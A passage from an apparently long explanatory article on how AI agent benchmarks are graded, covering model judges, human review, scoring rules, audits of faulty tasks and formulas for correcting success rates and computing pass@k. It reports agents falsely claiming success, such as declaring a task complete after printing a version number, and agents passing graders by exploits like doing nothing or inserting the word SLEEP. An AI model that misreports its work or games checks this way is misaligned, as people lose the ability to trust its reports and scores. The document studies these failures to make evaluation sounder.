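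The judge receives the request, the agent's final answer, the rubric and a list of the agent's tool calls. It returns a score from 0 to 1 with a brief reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all six coded checks on this task, but then created the same three folders again and was still reading messages when it reached its limit of 15 steps. The judge scored it 0. The environment may have contributed to this failure, because the simulated mailbox kept showing messages as they were at the start after the agent had moved them.

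The judge receives a list of tool calls that shows at most 100 characters of each call's arguments and 200 characters of its result, and the judge cannot open the mailbox. When the decisive detail is missing, the judge has to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

Some of the results suggest that this judge was lenient. In 54 of the tasks, the agent lacked a necessary tool or had the wrong person's mailbox. Sonnet 4.5 passed 48% of these tasks but 28% of the other 152. OpenAI's o3 passed two of the ten tasks about project boards without any tools for boards. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so this does not prove leniency. But the judge was the only grader for 43% of the 54 tasks, compared with 13% of the rest, so a judge more lenient than the coded checks would help explain the higher pass rate on the 54.

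A model judge can also be too strict, particularly when the evidence it needs has been cut. Zhu and colleagues ask suite builders for evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent, in agreement with human judgments and resistant to manipulation. Singh and colleagues report no comparison of their judge with experts or a second judge. Their judge also used the same model service as one of the tested agents, so it may have favoured that agent. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a judge model's biases carry over into its verdicts. Each rubric requires another model call, which costs more than running code but far less than an expert's time.

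### People

People can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) relies on human verdicts for AnalysisBench, a suite of 35 tasks in which the agent must install a software analysis tool and apply it to an open-source project. In one task, the agent must apply KLEE, a tool that explores the different paths a program can take, to masscan, a program that scans networks for open ports.

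To verify a trial, a person rebuilds the agent's setup from its files, runs it again and compares the output with that of a reference setup built by hand. KLEE, for example, should have created an output folder and made some progress in exploring paths, and its logs should refer to the project's own code. If the result is unclear, the person may run the same setup for longer but does not repair it. A shallow analysis can still pass, because the task is only to get the tool working on the project.

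Checking trials by hand is slow. Bouzenia and colleagues tested four agents with four models each, for a total of 560 trials per run of the suite. They ran the suite three times and verified one run by hand. One person did most of the checking and discussed odd cases with the others, but they did not measure how often a second person would have reached the same verdict. El Filali and Bedar consider expert judgment the highest-quality form of human evaluation but too expensive and slow for continuous use, so its main role is to check cheaper graders.

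Human reviewers can wrongly pass a trial or wrongly fail one. A hurried reviewer may overlook a fault, while one who expects a particular method may reject an unusual solution that works. Hiding the agent's name at least keeps its reputation from affecting the verdict. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict, and a task that doesn't meet it needs rewriting.

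### The agent's own verdict

The cheapest grader is the agent itself, which usually announces whether it has succeeded. Bouzenia and colleagues recorded these claims alongside the human verdicts. The averages over the four models were:

| Agent | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 78% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 97% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 57% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 91% | 79% |

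The agents' claims cover three runs and the verification only one, so chance could explain the small gaps between them, but not the large ones. With GPT-5-nano, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task in every run, and a person confirmed 9%. It would have ranked first among the agents by claimed success, but it came third by verified success.

Agents often stopped as soon as something appeared to work. Some printed the tool's version number and reported that the task was complete. Others ran the tool on a toy example, or built the project and skipped the analysis. An agent that never inspects the output can miss evidence that it failed.

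ExecutionAgent's average claimed and achieved success rates match only because its errors cancelled out. It claimed 63% and achieved 54% with GPT-5-mini, but claimed 50% and achieved 57% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Agents can fail to recognise their own success. In a task on the program curl, Mini-SWE-Agent completed the analysis and correctly reported three warnings, but concluded from an outdated status message that its environment had failed.

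AnalysisAgent, which Bouzenia and colleagues designed, can claim success only after a language model has reviewed its evidence. In a single run with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing this review reduced verified successes from 31 to 24, while false claims stayed at about three. The review seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to keep working, and less by making its claims more trustworthy.

A lack of error messages is also weak evidence of success. In EmailBench, 99.7% of Sonnet 4.5's tool calls completed without a detected failure, but it passed only 33.5% of the tasks.

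### From several checks to one verdict

Most tasks have more than one check, and the simplest rule is that all of them must pass. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compiles the scoring rules of 18 suites. Eleven define a pass, generally as a perfect result, such as passing every test in AppWorld or every checkpoint in OSWorld 2.0.

An all-must-pass rule prevents an agent from making up for a serious failure with several minor successes. But it also means that one faulty check can fail a good result. If ten checks each wrongly reject 1% of good results, and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 10%. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a language model's check of an exported video counts for 20% of the score. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the task, that check was skipped because an access key was missing, so no trial could score above 0.8 or count as complete.

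Another option is to give each check a weight, add up the score and set a pass mark. EmailBench combines this with checks that the agent must pass whatever its total. For a task with both kinds of grader, the score is

s = ½ × (score on coded checks) + ½ × (judge's score)

The agent passes if s is at least 0.5 and it passes every check marked as critical. A critical rubric counts as passed if the judge's score is at least 0.5. In the inbox task, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 on the coded checks and 0 on the rubric, so s was 0.5. That met the pass mark, but the trial failed only because the rubric was critical.

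A made-up example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer, and the rubric gives 0.40 for refunding the correct amount, 0.20 for using the original card, 0.15 for marking the order as returned, 0.15 for sending a confirmation and 0.10 for recording the reason. In trial A, the agent does everything except mark the order as returned and send the confirmation. In trial B, it refunds the wrong amount but does everything else. In trial C, it does everything except record the reason.

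| Rule | A (0.70) | B (0.60) | C (0.90) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| At least 0.65 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 67% |
| At least 0.80 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 33% |
| All checks | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0% |
| At least 0.50 and correct amount | Pass | Fail | Pass | 67% |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. The 0.65 mark and the critical check happen to give the same verdicts here, but the critical check makes the reason for failing B explicit and would still work if someone changed the weights. The exact mark matters less when few scores fall near it. Singh and colleagues plotted the scores of two EmailBench agents. Many scores were close to 0 or above 0.5 and few were in between, so a slightly lower mark would probably have changed few verdicts.

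An evaluator can also report the score itself. Seven of the 18 suites have no pass mark, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko declined to set one because they had already seen the scores. Partial credit separates a trial that nearly worked from one that achieved nothing, which is useful when agents rarely complete a task. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from scratch, and a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 74% of the tests per task, but a pass rate could show none of this progress.

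The disadvantage of partial credit is that an average score is not a success rate. An average of 70% could come from an agent that completes 70% of its tasks and scores zero on the rest, or from one that earns 70% on every task without completing any. Partial credit can also reward an agent for things that were already true when it started. For example, if a programming task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the median numbers in SWE-bench, an empty patch would pass 51 of the 52 tests and score 98% without fixing the bug.

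### Building a grader

Testing the grader before using it on agents would reveal most of the faults described above. This can be done in the following six steps.

1. **Write down the success condition.** It should say what must be true at the end, what must not have changed and which rules the agent has to follow along the way. Set the pass mark and critical checks at the same time. Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Anthropic mentions a problem found in Terminal-Bench, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the tests looked in one particular place.

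2. **Run the reference solution.** It should pass. If it doesn't, the fault is in the solution, the environment or the grader, and no agent's score means anything until someone has fixed it. Several repetitions will expose tests that pass only some of the time. Repeating this step before each later use of the suite would also catch changes like those to OSWorld's websites.

3. **Run an agent that does nothing.** It should fail. If the right course is to refuse a request, the grader needs to require something that inaction can't supply, such as a message explaining which rule forbids the refund. An empty reply is worth trying too, because a model judge in the browser suite WebArena accepted one as correct. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a compact version of the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, includes publishing the results of such trivial agents.

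4. **Try other correct results.** These might include a different repair, a number with fewer decimal places or the same steps in another harmless order. If one fails, either the grader should accept it or the task should rule it out explicitly.

5. **Try wrong results that look right.** For the refund task, an agent might pay the correct amount but also cancel another order. Zhu and colleagues found a good example in CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on websites. One type of attack tells a database to pause with the command SLEEP and measures the delay. The grader only looked for SLEEP in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran.

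6. **Compare the verdicts with human labels.** Run a few real agents and have people label a sample of passes and fails without knowing the grader's verdicts. Then read the trajectories where they disagree. Tasks with strange results deserve a closer look even if the labels agree: when a strong model fails every one of many trials, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation. After any change to the grader, repeat steps 2 to 5 and regrade every agent with the new version.

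## How often the verdicts are wrong

Some researchers who audit graders count faulty tasks, some recheck failed trials and others recheck passed trials, so "15% wrong" can mean 15% of tasks, of fails or of passes. None of these percentages directly shows how far off a success rate is.

### Correct work that fails

OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original suite. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported a second audit, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

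The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the overly strict tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails, because the test file crashes on the import before checking anything.

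A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the other common fault. The developer fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod` in one change, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are likely to be concentrated there. The audit gives no error rate for the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests that are too weak. Such tests make a task easier to pass, so an audit of frequently failed tasks will tend to miss them.

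Agents can pass some of the 82 tasks, so adding 16.4 points to an agent's score would also be wrong. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, yet the highest score had reached 95.5% by June 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the agent must have passed about 60 of the 82. An agent can sometimes guess the missing detail or reproduce a solution from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

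*SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a suite in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks, or 34.0%. Because the sample was random, we can estimate from it that about 520 tasks in the whole development set are faulty. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of the 68 tasks in their own update and left the other 47 unchanged.

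OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a suite of longer programming tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

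Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of a whole suite, although they leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. They also combine faults that lower pass rates with faults that raise them, so finding 30% of tasks broken does not mean that scores are 30 points too low. The engineers chose low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite, and the agent-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%. The best pass rate on the suite had already reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if all the broken tasks always failed.

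### Checking the fails themselves

An auditor can also check how many failed trials should have passed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* for 150 failed trials from five suites in which agents use websites or desktop software. They found that 23 of the fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. Accounting only for sampling error, the plausible range is 10.4% to 22.0%.

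Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed every trial, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the trials without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 trials on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, and for the remaining 46 trials they used the answer both models gave.

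In 16 of the 23 trials with wrong verdicts, the agent had accomplished the task but the grader rejected it, a false-fail rate of 10.7%. In one of these, a WebArena agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. The other seven trials had broken tasks. The agents did not accomplish them, so a better grader would not have helped. For example, an OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information, and an AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a test designed to block bots.

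| Suite | Failed trials checked | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The samples from each suite are too small to rank the graders. The overall figure of 15.3% also depends on how many trials the researchers took from each suite.

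The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 trials that everyone reviewed, reviewers judged between 7.7% (Claude) and 20.2% (one of the human groups) of the verdicts wrong. These trials were difficult, since they included every trial on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an auditor who reads only text logs may overestimate a grader's accuracy.

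Other graders wrongly fail agents less often. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classified 940 failures in a collection of automatically graded environments and attributed 95.0% to substantive mistakes by the agent and 3.1% to faults in the test software. Yet when reviewers checked 20 randomly chosen environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format (some graders required exact spacing that the instructions did not specify). Few verdicts may be wrong even when many tasks are faulty, because an agent may never run into the fault or may fail for another reason first.

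### Faulty work that passes

The audit of computer-use agents covered only runs marked as fails, so it could not detect false passes. One way to find false passes on programming tasks is to write better tests and run them on the patches that passed the old ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

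The new tests were built in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote tests from the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, then revised any that depended on incidental details of the reference solution. A program identified the lines of code that affect the fix or are affected by it, and the model wrote tests for any of those lines that no test had run.

In the second stage, the model wrote patches with deliberate, subtle mistakes that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved the same as the reference solution. The model then wrote another test for any wrong patch that passed the strengthened tests, and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent patch. The new tests caught at least one faulty patch on 198 of the 500 tasks after the first stage and on 251 after the second. Running every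 relevant line was therefore not enough, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

In one task, the agent has to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion, though they would crash on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so one could object that the new test demands more than the task did.

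New tests can have the same flaws as the old ones. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 of them the generated tests required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks instead lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

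The result also depends on how thoroughly the testers look for mistakes. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same suite, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches. A third team might find mistakes that Yu and colleagues missed.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used the same strengthened tests to compare error rates across agents. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, but the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a wider spread than chance would produce. Neighboring agents on the leaderboard typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so a small difference in false passes could easily determine which ranked higher.

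Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of agents that were neighbours in the ranking, but removing the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8. The original order of close neighbours was therefore mostly noise, and the corrected order is not much more reliable. Better tests helped more in identifying the strongest agents. The original verdicts left 23 of the 30 agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader, while the corrected ones narrowed this to a leading group of five.

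### Faults across ten suites

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used suites. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The team then ran experiments to measure how much particular faults could change a success rate. The table also includes CVE-Bench, which they helped repair.

| Suite | Fault | Possible effect on the success rate |
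|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent can pass by doing nothing or by printing the database | 40 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for the word SLEEP without checking that the command ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
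| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke the grader's checks | 28 points too low |

Some of these figures are upper limits and would overstate the error for most agents. For example, the 28 points for OSWorld is the share of Chrome tasks that no longer worked (13 of 46). An agent loses that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A real agent may pass the same tasks by handling them correctly, so subtracting 38 points from its airline score would also remove legitimate passes. The 38% is better used as a baseline, since an agent with a similar score has not shown that it can do better than an agent that does nothing. Reporting a separate pass rate for tasks that require a database change would make the difference between the two visible.

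### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The airline tasks in τ-bench also have some wrong reference solutions. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon checked the airline and retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The rules allow compensation only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. This customer wants neither, but the reference solution still issues a $150 certificate. In a retail task, the reference solution exchanges an item for an identical one, although the rules require a different version of the product.

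A wrong answer key can cause both kinds of error on the same task. An agent fails if it follows the airline's rules and leaves the database unchanged, but passes if it breaks them and hands out $150. These errors penalise careful agents in particular, so they may change rankings as well as scores.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Amazon audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks lists the kinds of error, including wrong passenger details, answers that contradict the rules, vague requests, and travel dates in the past. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on both sets and found significantly higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks. Part of that increase could come from a change in difficulty, because removing almost half the tasks also changes the mix.

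Wrong keys also affected how well the agents' confidence seemed to match their results. Rabanser and colleagues had asked agents how confident they were in their work, and the match was closer on the sound tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since adopted many corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, including some from Amazon and Anthropic. Older scores on these tasks are therefore not comparable with new ones.

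### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's grader with the judgement of four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

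The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it into the project's main code or ask for changes. They also gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

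The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards vary between reviewers and change over time, so METR treated 68% as the best result one could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. An acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were acceptable to the maintainers, or about 33% after adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

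The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. It remained when METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference was smaller when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

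METR also used each measure to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the automatic grader and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rougher than the acceptance rates because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified do not vary much in length.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so their passing verdicts were wrong. Others worked but were too wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. These still accomplished the task as stated, because the issue had asked for a repair. Counting all rejections as grading errors would therefore overstate how often the tests are wrong. But the maintainers' decisions are more relevant to a company that wants to know how many patches it can use without further work.

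METR cautions against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally receives comments and revises a patch. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, worked on old issues, and may have recognised some of the human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which made acceptance easier for the models.

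To calculate its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that the grader failed. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's check was also small and did not use a random sample of patches.

### Correcting the success rate

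If an auditor has checked random samples of an agent's passes and fails, the correction is simple. Let p be the observed success rate, f the share of passes that are false and g the share of fails that are false. Then

true rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose an agent has an observed success rate of 60%, but 18% of its passes and 10% of its fails are wrong. Its true success rate is 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 53.2%. These error rates can't be applied to another agent, even if the grader treats both agents the same way. A strong agent does little bad work that could pass by mistake, so a smaller share of its passes are wrong, and a larger share of its fails are likely to be wrong.

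Two other measures, sensitivity and specificity, depend less on how good the agent is. Sensitivity is the share of successful trials that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unsuccessful trials that it fails. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 wrongly fails 10% of successful trials, and one with a specificity of 0.85 wrongly passes 15% of unsuccessful trials.

The observed passes consist of good work that the grader accepted and bad work that it missed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this relationship as

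observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for success rates from a model judge, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated from trials that people have also labelled.

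With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the denominator is 0.75, so an observed rate of 0.30 gives a corrected rate of (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.20. The table shows this case and two others, with the share of each agent's verdicts that are wrong.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate | Passes that are false | Fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% | 15% |
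| 0.80 | 0.87 | 2.5% | 43% |

The same grader overstates the weak agent's success rate and understates the strong agent's. At a true rate of 0.60, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the measured success rate is exactly right even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong. The last column also shows why audits of failed trials can give alarming results for strong agents. As an agent improves, it fails less often, so the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the trials marked as failures.

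METR's adjustment is a special case of this formula, with the maintainers as the grader. Dividing by 0.68 is correct if the maintainers would accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones (a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1). If they would also accept some bad patches, the adjusted rates are too high.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives unstable results for a poor grader. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so no calculation can recover the true rate. If they add up to 1.1, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed percentage becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the range of plausible results can widen sharply in such cases.

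The corrected rate can also be negative, if the observed rate is below 1 − specificity, or over 100%, if the observed rate is above the sensitivity. The cause may be chance in a small sample, or estimates of sensitivity and specificity that do not fit these trials. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The model's specificity was 0.968, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

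When a grader gives no positive verdicts, the formula returns zero or less regardless of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that looked for defects in a transaction agent's work and flagged none in one batch. In such a case, auditing the unflagged cases is the only way to find out how many defects the judge missed.

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) separately corrected the rates for two conditions of an interactive test and carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The difference between the two rates could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the correction could not show which was higher. The people or models that supply the labels also make mistakes, as the computer-use audit found, but the formula assumes their labels are correct.

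Grader errors are most serious for comparisons when their rates differ between agents, because the wrong agent can then come out ahead. If the rates are the same, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 shrinks every gap between agents' pass rates by a quarter but leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose that agent A succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 56%. The grader accepts 90% of the good work of both. It accepts 15% of A's bad work but 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are of a kind that the tests do not cover. The observed rates are

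A: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.600

B: 0.90 × 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.636

B leads by 3.6 points, although its true success rate is 4 points lower than A's. Correcting both agents' scores with A's specificity of 0.85 leaves A at 60.0% and raises B to 64.8%, which widens the false lead to 4.8 points.

The strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified suggest that such differences are real. They rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of passing patches, depending on the agent. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that in 11 of the 18 neighbouring pairs, the two agents' inflation differed significantly and by more than the gap between their scores. A difference in the share of false passes does not by itself prove a difference in specificity, because that share also depends on the agent's true success rate. But these agents' scores were fairly close, so different kinds of mistakes probably explain part of the difference.

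The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's trials. The evaluator can then estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each agent, or start from the labels themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method of the second kind:

estimated rate = human rate on the labelled trials + λ × (grader's rate on the other trials − grader's rate on the labelled trials)

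The evaluator chooses λ, the weight given to the grader's verdicts, to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people judge 50% of an agent's labelled trials successful, while the grader passes 55% of those trials and 58% of the rest. With λ equal to 1, the estimate is 50 + (58 − 55), or 53%. If the grader's verdicts are almost unrelated to the human labels, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the labels. Either way, the evaluator does not have to use labels from one agent's trials to estimate the grader's errors on another's.

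## Calculating pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Even with perfectly accurate verdicts, an evaluator still has to turn them into a rate, and repeated trials allow more than one. Suppose agent A makes five trials of each task in a ten-task suite, with these results:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 5 trials | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

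Pass@1 is the average of the ten tasks' pass rates:

pass@1 = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.60

Pass@1 estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which is useful when someone can run the agent several times and keep the best result. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it suits users who need the agent to get the same task right every time. Both pass@k and pass^k are averaged over tasks, and both equal pass@1 when k is 1.

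If an agent's true probability of passing a task is p, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, only how many trials the agent passed, such as three out of five.

### Counting groups of trials

The standard solution is to consider every possible group of k trials from those already run. In the usual notation, n is the number of trials of one task, c is the number that passed, and C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k trials from n trials. For example, five trials form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs.

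On task 6, agent A passed three trials and failed two. Of the ten possible pairs of these trials, three contain two passes, six contain one pass and one fail, and one contains two fails. The estimate of pass^2 for this task is 0.3, the share of pairs in which both trials pass. The estimate of pass@2 is 0.9, the share in which at least one trial passes.

In general, C(c, k) groups contain only passes and C(n − c, k) contain only fails. For each task, this gives

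pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is zero when there are fewer than k passes, and C(n − c, k) is zero when there are fewer than k failures. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages the results.

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that if the whole evaluation were repeated many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any two trials are independent, so the chance that both pass is p². The estimate of pass^2 is an average over such pairs, so its expected value is also p². The overlap between pairs affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this kind of argument to prove that the pass@k formula is unbiased.

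For k = 2, the ten tasks give

pass@2 = (4 × 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.70

pass^2 = (4 × 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.50

For k = 5, the only possible group is all five trials. Agent A passed eight tasks at least once and four tasks every time, so pass@5 is 0.80 and pass^5 is 0.40. The full results are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
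| pass^k | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The pass@k formula comes from the 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Earlier, Kulal and colleagues had generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed. That method is also unbiased, but the result can vary a lot because it uses only one group of k programs. The 2021 paper used 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for τ-bench, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

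For large n, the number of groups becomes enormous. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, which can cause numerical errors in a program. It is safer to multiply a series of fractions:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next trial picked is a failure, given that all the earlier picks were failures. For task 6 with k = 2, the product is 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.1, which matches the one pair out of ten in which both trials failed.

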